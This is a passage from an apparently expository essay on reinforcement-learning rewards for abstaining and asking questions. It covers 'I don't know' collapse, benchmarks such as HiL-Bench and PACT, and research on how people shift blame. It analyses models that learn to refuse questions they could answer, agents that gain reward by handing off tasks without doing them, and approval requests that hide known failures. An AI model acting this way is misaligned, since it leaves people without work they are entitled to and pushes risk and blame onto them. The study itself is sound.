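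When abstaining earned −1, the same as an error, the models answered nearly every question. When it earned −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly on all three question sets. Raising the reward for abstaining further had little effect, and the share answered sometimes rose when it should have fallen.

In the main experiments they also tried a credit of +0.5. These are the shares of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered:

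| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

Tripling the break-even probability changed coverage by less than 5 points on each benchmark. On PopQA, the model with the highest credit answered the most questions. Across three models and three benchmarks, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases.

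Zhang and colleagues describe the jump between −1 and −0.9 but don't explain it. The group calculation offers one explanation. They sampled five responses per question, so a single abstention among four errors has an advantage of √4, or 2, at any credit above −1, and 0 at exactly −1. This would produce roughly a sudden change at that point followed by a plateau.

This is only an inference, and a simpler explanation is possible. When the credit for abstaining is −1, abstaining never scores better than guessing. At −0.9, it scores better on any question where the chance of success is below 5%. If the model has almost no chance on many of the questions, it would be right to stop answering them once the credit rose slightly above −1. And if it knows most of the others well, raising the break-even probability from 25% to 75% would change few decisions. Telling the two explanations apart would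 require knowing the model's chance of success on each question. The simpler explanation does not easily account for the PopQA results, where the model answered more questions when the credit was higher.

The credit sometimes has a larger effect. In *TruthRL*, raising it from 0 to +0.5 increased abstention by almost ten points. Those models had retrieved documents to work from, so their groups probably contained more right answers, and the size of the credit matters in such groups.

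### Why the usual safeguard fails

Che and colleagues show that collapse can also happen with simpler algorithms that don't normalize the advantages, and that a standard safeguard does little to prevent it.

They split the model's behaviour into two decisions, whether to answer and what to say. A number *v*, which they call the gate, controls the first. The probability of answering is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*v*)), so the model answers 88% of the time when *v* is 2, half the time when it is 0, and about once in 10,000 times when it is −9.2.

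Abstaining earns 0, and *m* is the average reward for answering the question. Training therefore pushes *v* up when *m* is positive and down when it is negative, by an amount proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) × *m*.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. A model that almost never answers gets almost no feedback about answering, so training barely pushes it to start answering again, even on questions it would get right.

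Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) If the original model answered 88% of the time, one would expect the penalty to pull a model that never answers back towards that rate. But the pull contains the same factor. With *v*₀ as the original value of the gate and β as the strength of the penalty, the total push on *v* is

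*p*(1 − *p*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

Suppose answering loses 1 point on average and β is 0.001, the value that Gao's and Pan's groups used. When *v* has fallen from 2 to −9.2, the KL penalty offsets only about 1% of the push towards abstaining, and the factor outside the brackets has made both almost zero. The penalty would balance the push only after *v* had fallen by 1,000. If a model that started out answering 88% of the time stopped answering entirely, the penalty would lower its average reward by only about 0.002.

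Another common safeguard, a bonus for keeping the model's choices varied, fades in the same way. Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction would keep the model answering some of the time, but developers don't normally use that version.

### When the collapse happens

In Che and colleagues' theory, one of the three conditions for a collapse is that answering every question loses reward on average, meaning the average chance of being right is below the break-even probability. In one of their simulations, the average chance was 55%. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the break-even probability was 50%, and there was no collapse. With a penalty of 4.5, it was 82%, and the simulated model ended up answering nothing, even when it could tell good questions from bad ones well enough that it should have answered 47% of them.

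The questions must also share what the paper calls a bounded readout. In a bounded readout, the model's internal confidence signal stays within fixed limits, and the model uses the same few parameters to turn that signal into a decision on every question. Training that lowers the gate for hard questions therefore lowers it for easy ones too. If each question had its own gate, each would settle close to the right decision, and there would be no collapse.

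Finally, the model must have the option to abstain during training. Che and colleagues propose a remedy that removes this option by making the model always answer and state its confidence.

A collapse can be hard to notice because the average reward rises while it happens. Their experiments with language models used a mixture in which 80% of the questions were hard, with a 15% to 35% chance of a right answer, and 20% were easy, with a chance of at least 90%. Taking 25% and 95% as typical values, and a penalty of 4.5, the average rewards are:

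| Policy | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | −2.36 |
| Answer a random tenth of the questions | 10% | −0.24 |
| Answer nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 20% | +0.15 |

A model that starts by answering every question gains 2.36 points if it stops answering altogether. Learning to answer only the easy questions would gain it another 0.15. On a graph of average reward, this collapse looks like steady progress that levels off just below 0. A developer who also tracked the share of easy questions the model answers would see the problem at once.

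If the algorithm normalizes the advantages, it distorts the incentives again once answers become rare. In a group with seven abstentions and one answer, a right answer gets an advantage of +√7 and a wrong one −√7, whether the penalty for an error is 1, 4.5 or 9. Normalization now cancels the effect of the penalty's size, as it did with the credit for abstaining earlier in training. The break-even probability is therefore 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose.

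If the intended threshold is 82%, training now encourages the model to answer questions it has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, which the penalty was supposed to prevent. As the model answers these questions more often, the penalty takes effect again and pushes the answer rate back down. Che and colleagues calculate that the rate settles at roughly one answer per group of sampled responses, so it depends on how many responses the developer samples per question. When they trained a small gate on signals from a real language model, the push on rare answers was indeed the same for every penalty.

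### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues then trained whole models on short factual questions, starting with three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of an answer. Refusing ended the response. They compared each response's reward with the average for the others in its group but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalization can't explain the results.

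The researchers tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. Within ten updates of the model's weights, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer correctly, and when the researchers forced it to respond, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout.

In three control runs, the researchers used the same questions and random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping their KL penalty. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. So the penalties for errors on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the push from the reward was 0 and the pull from the KL penalty was below 0.0000000002, as expected from the shared factor.

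The larger Qwen2.5-7B refused more often from the start. Given the option to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Within ten updates it collapsed to almost never answering, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more. The control run started from the same point and rose to 93% in ten updates, then to 100%.

Unlike the smaller model, the 7B model eventually recovered. The median returned to 1.0 between updates 6,310 and 7,943, but the average only reached 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could have answered. This was a single run, and the theory suggests that the time to recovery can vary enormously. Few developers would train for that long. Gao and colleagues trained on at most 300 batches of questions, and Pan and colleagues reported results after 20 steps.

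### Why other models kept answering

*TruthRL* used the same kind of reward and cut errors sharply without a collapse. Pan and colleagues also improved abstention while preserving accuracy. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because both groups set the penalty at 1, so normalization couldn't replace it with a different value. They add that careful selection or retrieved documents may have made the training questions easy enough that answering everything didn't lose reward. If answering everything did lose reward, the average reward would rise over a normal training run even during a collapse.

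The second point fits *TruthRL*'s main result well. With retrieved documents, the Llama model trained only for right answers got most of the CRAG questions right, so answering everything earned more than abstaining. The point fits the results without retrieval less well. There, the same kind of training gave 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong, so answering everything earned less than abstaining, at least on the test questions. Yet the model trained with the three-valued reward got 38.7% right and 16.3% wrong, and abstained on the other 45%. The untrained model got only slightly more right, at 40.1%.

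One reason may be that answering everything lost only about 0.14 points per question, compared with more than 2 in Che and colleagues' mixture. Their third argument, about the rising reward, doesn't help here because Wei and colleagues measured right answers and abstentions directly.

The details of training clearly matter too. Three groups have reported results for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions without retrieval, all with rewards of +1, 0 and −1:

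| Trained by | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 23.5% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30.1% | 49.4% | 20.5% |

The model and the rewards were the same, but abstention ranged from 49% to 83%, so the rewards alone don't determine how often a trained model abstains. Gao's group had the model answer directly, while Zhang's had it write out some reasoning first and trained it for longer. Nobody varied these details one at a time, so the table doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

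It is also unclear how often developers will meet the conditions for collapse. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge that scores answers +1, 0 or −1. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above 0. The researchers infer that most of the others would start to drift towards abstaining if developers used those scores as the training reward. The inference assumes that a model refuses whenever its confidence falls below a sharp threshold, and newer models may score better.

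### What carries over to agents

The experiments that found a collapse used short factual questions, and none involved an agent working with people. Che and colleagues tested whole models from only one family, Qwen2.5, on question mixtures chosen to meet the first condition. Their proofs don't fully cover ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and what to say, although their experiments did use such models. Che and colleagues also gave the models a built-in token for refusing and didn't test refusals in free text. Gao and colleagues did test free-text refusals and still saw abstention reach 100% in one setup, but they didn't check whether the cause was the one Che and colleagues describe.

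Some agents that ask questions are trained in similar ways. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses GRPO to train conversational agents that mark clarifying questions with special tokens. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) normalizes one part of its reward across attempts at the same prompt. *PACT* (2026) trains a robot assistant to choose between two tokens, Ask and NoAsk. This choice closely resembles Che and colleagues' gate, but *PACT* uses a different algorithm.

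Similar training doesn't always make this collapse likely. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a simulated user answers the agent's questions, but the agent still has to produce a final answer, so asking doesn't let it escape the task. If seven payment agents guess the rounding rule and fail, and an eighth asks about it and succeeds, the large advantage for asking is deserved.

The risk is greater with terminal asks. For these, the first condition becomes that trying every task earns less on average than asking every time. A set of hard repairs could meet this condition even without a penalty for failure. If the agent can fix 30% of them and a terminal ask earns 0.5, always asking earns more than always trying, and training could teach the agent to hand off the easy repairs along with the hard ones. But a coding agent can stop and ask at any of dozens of steps, often after reading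 files that show how hard the job is. The experiments on single questions can't establish whether that gives it enough information to keep trying the easy repairs.

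## Published rewards for questions and what each pays for giving up

The collapse experiments rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Other groups have published the rewards they used to train chat models, coding agents and simulated robots to ask questions. From these, we can calculate the total reward a system would get for asking and then never finishing the task, which ranges from the maximum reward to a large penalty.

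### A reward for finding missing facts

In HiL-Bench, a benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, the four models in the main test completed 75% to 89% of coding and database tasks when given complete instructions and three tries per task. The researchers then removed, made vague or contradicted three to five facts in each task and let the agents ask a simulated human about them. The completion rate fell to between 4% and 24%.

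Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the four. Its pass rate fell from 91% to 39% on database tasks and from 69% to 9% on coding tasks. Among the newer models on the paper's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 did best, with 29% overall. Models released since may do better.

Part of the fall comes from the benchmark's design, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass a task. On database tasks, Claude resolved 61% of the gaps. If it had the same independent chance with each one, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task 14% of the time, and would do so in at least one of three tries 36% of the time, which is close to its actual pass rate of 39%. The estimate is rough, since the same method predicts a pass rate below 1% for GPT-5.4, which actually passed 17%. But it shows how an agent can ask about most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks.

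The agents mostly asked too few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task and resolved 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions and resolved 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Developers who reward questions are therefore responding to a real shortage of good questions.

Being able to ask also changed how the agents failed. On coding tasks, a larger share of their failures came from unfinished work, such as partial implementations. Trinh and colleagues think this happened because the models didn't know how to use the option well, though it could look like avoidance. On database tasks, Gemini moved in the opposite direction, and the share of its tool-use failures in which it never took the critical step fell from 56% to 18%. Another language model classified these failures, and the 18% is based on only 17 cases.

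The benchmark scores an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. A simple average of precision and recall would be 44%. The formula therefore makes it hard to get a good score by asking about everything.

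Ask-F1 doesn't measure whether the agent finishes the task, which is why the pass rate matters as well. The reward that Trinh and colleagues used to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, has the same limitation. A question earns +0.3 if it targets one of the gaps, and −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats an answered question. At the end, the agent also earns the share of gaps it found, so finding all of them adds 1. The total includes nothing for completing the task. On a task with four gaps, the rewards are:

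| What the agent does | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks four relevant questions and finishes the task | 2.2 | 100% |
| Asks four relevant questions and stops | 2.2 | 100% |
| Asks four relevant questions and 12 irrelevant ones | 1.0 | 40% |
| Asks one relevant question | 0.55 | 40% |
| Asks nothing and guesses | 0 | 0% |
| Asks only "How would you like me to proceed?" | −0.1 | 0% |

The simulated human treats vague questions as irrelevant, so an agent gets no reward for asking the same generic question on every task. But once an agent has found all four gaps, it gets a reward of 2.2 whether it then writes correct code, broken code or no code.

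The reward also encourages questions that are unlikely to help. A question with probability *q* of being relevant earns 0.3*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive when *q* is above 25%. On a task with four gaps, finding a new one also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the threshold to about 15%.

The reward takes little account of the developer's time. The agent gets +0.3 for a relevant question even if the developer needs half an hour to look up the answer. The reward also discourages the agent from combining questions, though a developer might well prefer a single interruption. The simulated human matches each message to at most one gap, so one message about all four gaps earns at most 0.55, while four separate messages earn 2.2.

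The agent often can't combine its questions because it discovers the gaps at different points in its work. This also makes it harder to give up at the start. Claude resolved far fewer gaps when it couldn't explore the database, so the reward indirectly encourages the agent to explore. But once it has resolved the last gap, the agent has nothing more to gain, and it may not have written any code yet.

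Pass rates nevertheless rose after training, on both coding and database tasks. The most likely reason is that no agent could pass without the answers, so once the model had learned to get them, it could pass more tasks with the skills it already had. Stopping early also earned no more reward than carrying on, so nothing in the reward discouraged the model's habit of finishing tasks. A small penalty for long runs would have made stopping early score higher.

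It is unclear whether the habit would survive longer training. The researchers trained on 120 tasks of each kind and tested on 30, so one task changes a pass rate by more than 3 points. The instructions for every task also had gaps to find. If they had been complete, the same reward would have been 0 whether the agent finished the task or did nothing.

### A penalty for still asking at the end

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses a reward under which a model scores poorly if it never answers. The paper studies language models that answer questions in conversation, not agents that work on files or databases. The researchers took existing questions in mathematics, medicine and general reasoning, and removed details that affect the answer. One original question described a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, and asked for a diagnosis based on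 his ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The altered version mentioned only a patient with chest pain.

The model can ask about the missing details for a limited number of turns. A second language model plays the user, reveals only what the model asks for, and marks each turn against a checklist:

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Asks about every missing detail | 1.0 |
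| Before the last | Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of them | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Answers | −2.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers incorrectly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Suppose a model asks about every missing detail on its first turn and has one turn left. If the rewards for the two turns are summed, its total is 2.0 if it then answers correctly, 0 if it answers incorrectly and −1.0 if it asks again. Whatever happened earlier, ending with an answer earns at least 1 point more than ending with a question. With *a* = −2 and λ = 1, the break-even probability is −50%, so the model should answer however unlikely it is to be right.

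This removes the incentive to ask for help just to avoid a hard task, but it also favors guessing over a justified request, since a wrong diagnosis gets −1.0 and asking for one more ECG detail gets −2.0. That does little harm in this setup, because the simulated user can supply every missing detail. A real patient may not know what their ECG shows, and a model that can't find out should probably refer them to a doctor.

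Before the last turn, the reward instead favors asking questions. An answer gets −2.0 and a pointless question only −0.8. This makes sense while important details are missing, as they are at the start of every training conversation. But the published formula doesn't account for whether the model has since learned everything it needs. Taken literally, it would penalize a well-informed model less for a useless question than for a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues do count redundant questions when they evaluate models, and they report that training made conversations more efficient and answers more accurate.

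Unlike the HiL-Bench reward, this one is highest for a single message that covers everything. If rewards add up across turns, though, a model could get more by splitting its questions, because two partial questions would total 1.6, compared with 1.0 for one complete question.

### Deciding whether a question was needed

The household robot in *PACT* can't give up by asking. It works with simulated people, and at each step it infers what the person wants, decides whether to ask about it, and then acts. The risk is that it asks too often or too rarely. Its reward depends on whether the question was needed, with *c* as the penalty for asking:

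| Robot's choice | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −1 | 1 |
| Ask first | 1 − *c* | −*c* |

Let *p* be the chance that the robot would help correctly without asking. Acting immediately then earns 2*p* − 1 on average. Asking earns 1 − *c* if the robot would have been wrong and −*c* if it would have been right, for an average of 1 − *p* − *c*. Asking therefore pays better when

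*p* < (2 − *c*)/3.

If *c* is 0.2, for example, the robot should ask when its chance of being right is below 60%.

That threshold is surprisingly low. In the simulation, the person tells the robot what they want and the robot uses the answer, so it should normally help correctly after asking. Suppose correct help is worth 1 to the person, wrong help is worth −1 and answering a question costs them *c*. Asking is then worth 1 − *c*, whether or not the robot would have guessed right, and the person prefers a question whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*/2. The two thresholds are far apart:

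| Penalty for asking | Robot earns more by asking when *p* is below | Person prefers a question when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |

The difference arises because a robot that asks an unneeded question loses *c* and also gets no credit for helping correctly. If the robot is 80% likely to be right and *c* is 0.2, acting immediately is worth 0.6 to the person on average and asking is worth 0.8, but the reward for asking averages 0. Training on this reward would therefore discourage some questions that the person would have welcomed, rather than encourage the robot to ask questions to avoid hard tasks.

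The reward also requires deciding which questions were needed. In *PACT*, an automated judge does this by comparing the robot's choices with the simulated person's actual wishes, which the simulation stores. A question was needed if the robot would have chosen wrongly without asking it. In a real home, someone would have to review each question and work out what the robot would have done without it.

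Under this definition, whether a question is needed depends on the robot's own ability. Suppose the robot's records show that someone always wants coffee at ten, but the robot overlooks this and would have brought tea. Its question counts as needed and earns 0.8 if *c* is 0.2. Checking the records and acting correctly would have earned 1, so the robot gains only 0.2 by doing the work itself. If training also deducted more than 0.2 for that work, the robot would earn more by asking.

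HiL-Bench uses a stricter definition. Its reviewers accepted a gap only if the agent couldn't find or infer the answer from anything available to it, including the code, tests and database. For example, the payment agent might ask why the refund was one cent too low when the bug was visible in the code. *PACT*'s definition would count that question as needed if the agent would have failed to fix the bug without asking, but HiL-Bench would count it as irrelevant.

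### How developers set the price of a question

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repair software, work in a command-line terminal and handle customer-service requests. A cheap model does the work, and a separate program decides when to consult a more capable and expensive model. The program's reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, minus a fixed charge for each consultation that is based on actual spending.

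The charge for each consultation is a chosen weight, 0.10 by default, multiplied by the average cost of one consultation and divided by the average cost of consulting at every opportunity. For instance, if consulting at every opportunity meant four consultations, each would carry a charge of 0.025. A consultation would then be worth making if it raised the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. Four consultations without a finished task would earn −0.1, so an agent would gain nothing by asking and giving up.

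On 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, the cheap model succeeded 18% of the time alone and the expensive one 62%. With selective consultation, the cheap model succeeded 48% of the time, and the total cost was $22, compared with $46 for using the expensive model throughout.

In that setup, the price reflects a real cost because the adviser is a model that charges for use. The developers only have to choose how much a completed task is worth relative to that cost. A person's attention has no such set price, and a fixed charge would also be the same whether a question takes ten seconds or an hour to answer.

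Another option is to limit the number of questions. Sowietzki and colleagues allow at most four consultations per task, and *PACT* has a daily limit. With a limit alone, the agent faces no penalty for asking until it reaches the limit, and then it can't ask at all. This protects the person from endless questions but doesn't measure how much each one burdens them. A robot that uses up its daily questions in the morning can't ask any in the evening, even if the person was busy in the morning and would gladly have answered later.

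A limit on questions chosen only to maximize success is likely to be too generous. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to respond to requests such as "Bring the cup" when there were several cups in the home. The robots could ask about an object's appearance, size or location and got yes-or-no answers from a simulated user. They succeeded more often when they could ask more questions. Extra information will often help a robot, but a person may not want to keep answering.

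The same experiment suggests why developers reward questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues used a language model with full knowledge of the simulated home to work out intermediate goals and useful sequences of questions, and they based the training rewards on these. Robots rewarded only for reaching the intermediate goals performed little better than chance, so rewarding progress on the task wasn't enough to teach them what to ask.

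Evaluation scores can also penalize questions. *PACT* divides the number of steps on which the robot helped correctly by the number of steps plus the number of questions. Suppose a robot that asks no questions is right on 6 of 12 steps, for a score of 0.5. A question improves the score only if it adds more than half a correct step on average. For a robot that is right on 9 of 12 steps, a question has to add more than three-quarters of a correct step. A question therefore has to add more as the robot improves, even though the person takes just as long to answer it. The researchers acknowledge a related limitation, that the score counts all questions equally.

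Developers can also state the penalty for asking for help with each task, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did in their prompts. The penalty can then vary with the actual burden on the person who helps, but only if someone knows how large that burden is.

In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), several language models work together on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge problems. Each can endorse another's solution, write a new one or defer to an expert. If a model defers, the expert's solution replaces its own, and the model is rewarded as if it had solved the problem itself, minus a penalty. Yang, Cao and colleagues set the penalty by testing which values worked best.

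This is a full handoff, and it can earn a high reward. Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time and writing a new solution carries a penalty of 0.05. The penalty for deferring then determines when a model earns more by handing over the problem than by writing its own solution:

| Penalty for deferring | Average reward for deferring | Deferring pays when the model's chance of success is below |
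|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 50% |

The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 0.5 and used a separate set of problems to choose among them, balancing accuracy against reliance on the expert. They did not measure how long the expert needed or what else the expert could have been doing. In most experiments the expert was another language model, but a smaller study used people with PhD-level expertise. A penalty tuned this way may suit the benchmark, but it is little evidence of whether a person would want the handoff.

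The penalty alone reduced deferrals only slightly. On problems from AMC, a school mathematics competition, training with this reward lowered deferrals from 24% to 20% of decisions, while accuracy went from 33.3% to 32.5%. When the researchers also trained the models on the expert's solutions, deferrals fell to 12% and accuracy rose to 35.8%, so the models needed less help largely because they had learned from those solutions.

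That benefit depends on the expert writing out a full solution each time. The penalty is the same however long this takes.

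## What a handoff passes to the person

Besides taking a person's time, a handoff can give her the remaining work, the risk of a bad outcome, and the responsibility for that outcome. A terminal ask can give her all three, but other requests may give her only some of them. If the payment agent asks for a missing test-server password, the developer spends a minute finding it and the agent still does the repair. If it asks her to approve a finished patch, she has little work to do but becomes responsible for allowing the change.

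A handoff passes risk to the person in a slightly odd sense, because the agent never had any money or customers to lose. Before the handoff, a bad outcome would have lowered the agent's reward. Afterwards the reward is settled, so a bad outcome can only harm people.

### Two messages about the same refund

Suppose a customer is due half of a $20.05 order, which is $10.025. The shop's code rounds half cents to the nearest even cent and pays $10.02, but the test expects $10.03. After reading the code, the agent could write:

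"The code rounds half cents to the nearest even cent, but the test checks that they round up. I tried rounding up in a scratch copy, and the test passed. I can't see the bank contract, so I don't know which rule applies. If half cents round up, I can fix the code in one line, and some refunds will rise by a cent. If not, the code is right and the test needs changing. I haven't changed any of your files."

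Or it could just write "How would you like me to proceed?" Either message can end the episode, but they leave the developer with different jobs:

| | Detailed message | "How would you like me to proceed?" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Look up one rule in the contract | Reproduce the error, read the code, discover that the rule matters, then look it up |
| Risk | A cent too much or too little on some refunds | Unknown until she has investigated |
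| Responsibility | Choosing the rounding rule, which was her decision anyway | The whole repair, including any edits the agent has already made |

The bare question can also lead her to choose a rounding rule without knowing there was a choice, for example if she replies "just make the test pass".

Sometimes a handoff passes on responsibility but almost no work. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which tests customer-service agents on simulated customers, describes a customer who wants a price difference refunded as a gift card instead of through PayPal. The agent explains that it can't change the refund because the exchange has already gone through. The customer calls this unfair and asks again, and the agent transfers the conversation to a human. The paper classifies this as an unnecessary escalation, since the agent could have completed or refused the request itself. The employee who takes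 over has nothing to investigate but is now responsible for refusing the customer.

The person who receives the handoff may not be the one who bears the risk. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that an agent's actions can affect people who neither delegated the task nor operate the system. For example, if the developer picks the wrong rounding rule, her customers lose the cents.

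### Costs that the training reward leaves out

In many of the setups described so far, the "person" who answers the agent is a program that costs almost nothing to run. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), testing a chat agent on 108 scenarios with simulated users took 12 minutes and cost $0.17. The paper estimates that two human evaluators would need 27 hours each and cost $1,080 in total. These figures are for evaluation, but the same price difference makes simulated helpers attractive for training, which can take many thousands of episodes.

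A simulated helper also answers the fiftieth question as readily as the first, and it is usually right because the designers gave it the missing facts. A real developer may be asleep or in a meeting, or may misremember the rounding rule. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, uses GPT-4.1 as its default simulated user. When other models played the user on a set of 60 tasks, their participation still improved the results, but by varying amounts. So the benefit of asking depends partly on who answers, even among language models. These results don't show how much effort a real person would have needed to put in to achieve the same gain.

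A terminal ask also settles the agent's reward before the developer starts on the refund code, so the reward is the same whether she needs two minutes or two hours.

Approvals can hide failures in a similar way. Suppose a patch has an 80% chance of working. The grader gives 1 point for a working patch, deducts 1 for a broken patch that the developer didn't approve, and gives 0 for a broken patch that the developer did approve. Applying the patch without asking earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the developer approves every patch without reading it, asking first raises the average to 0.8, but refunds break just as often. An outcome reward that ignored the approval would avoid this problem, but only for failures that appear before the episode ends. If refunds started failing a week later, the agent would already have received the full point.

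### A ledger for ten repairs

The agent's score and the total time can rise together. Suppose the developer has ten failing tests like the one in the payment code. The agent has a 40% chance of fixing each one, and failed attempts do no damage. A working repair scores 1, a failed one 0 and a handoff 0.5. Each attempt takes the agent five minutes, and the developer takes another five to review it. A repair she does herself takes 40 minutes. If the agent investigates for five minutes and writes a detailed report, she reads it in four minutes and saves ten minutes on the repair. A bare question takes the agent one minute and the developer two.

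| Minutes for ten repairs | Agent tries all ten | Agent hands off all ten with reports | Agent hands off all ten with bare questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's work | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Developer's reading and reviewing | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Developer's repairs | 240 | 300 | 400 |
| **Total time** | **340** | **390** | **430** |
| **Agent's total reward** | **4.0** | **5.0** | **5.0** |

When the agent asks bare questions instead of trying the tasks, its reward rises by 25%. Total time rises by 26%, and the developer's share of that time rises from 290 minutes to 420.

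The agent also gets no extra reward for writing the more useful report. If the grader deducted 0.01 points for each minute of the agent's work, the reports would score 4.5 and the bare questions 4.9, so training would favour the message that helps the developer least.

With these times, an attempt saves the developer time on average if its chance of success is above 7.5%, but the reward favours an attempt only above 50%. This assumes failed attempts do no damage. If she also needed more than about 22 minutes to undo each of the six failures, the bare questions would take less of her time than the attempts.

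### Who gets the blame

Blame is harder to measure than minutes, but economists have measured it by letting people pay to punish each other. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) divided students in Zurich into groups of four. One member, the dictator, could split 20 points equally, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for himself and a second member and one each for the other two. He could also delegate the choice to the second member, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the two members with no say in the split, chosen at random, could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

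Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second member chose the unfair split, most of the punishment fell on the second member, who lost 3.96 points on average, while the dictator lost 1.31.

Dictators delegated much more often when punishment was possible (56%) than when it wasn't (17%). Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for splitting fairly and 4.73 for splitting unfairly. When another set of participants played ten rounds, the share of decisions delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Bartling and Fischbacher think the dictators were learning that delegating earned them more.

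Handing over a decision didn't remove all the blame. When dictators could delegate only to a simulated die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time, they lost 2.98 points after an unfair roll and 4.64 when they chose unfairly themselves. Delegating to a person shifted more of the blame than delegating to the die did. The effect also depends on which part of the decision someone passes on. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame*, a spokesperson in some cases merely announced the dictator's decision, and recipients punished both of them.

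Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility based on how much each person's move raised the chance of the bad outcome. In the main experiment, 39% of groups ended with the unfair split. After a dictator delegated, the chance was 40%, and the second member's choice of that split raised it to 100%. Based on participants' actual choices, the dictator therefore bears about 2% of the responsibility and the second member 98%. But the dictator's share of the points the two lost was 25%, so people held delegators somewhat more responsible than this measure implies.

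The measure is also useful for judging an agent's handoff, because it depends on how each party changed the odds of a bad outcome, not on who acted last. If the agent knows that a patch fails for refunds in another currency and leaves this out of its approval request, it has raised those odds before the developer responds.

### When the last person had little control

The second member in the experiment had a free choice, knew exactly what each option would do, and gained four points from the unfair one. A developer who gets a bare question may have none of these advantages. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed for failures they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the automated system's reputation.

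One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves amid alarms, and they responded wrongly to a stall they could have corrected. News reports focused on their mistakes, although Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on that model.

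Elish notes that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. The test doesn't cover what happens after that, and neither does a grader that gives full credit for asking once the agent has sent its question. In both cases, the automated part can pass even when the machine and person together fail.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had to take over with misleading information. They shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator for the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which remained full. An agent that hands over only a question creates a much milder version of the same problem, because the developer has to decide without the information the agent gathered.

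Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the software and its manufacturer, partly because investigators had assigned fault before the accidents became widely known. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and her cases are famous accidents. They show that a person can be blamed for a system's failure, but not how often this would happen to a developer whose agent broke some refunds.

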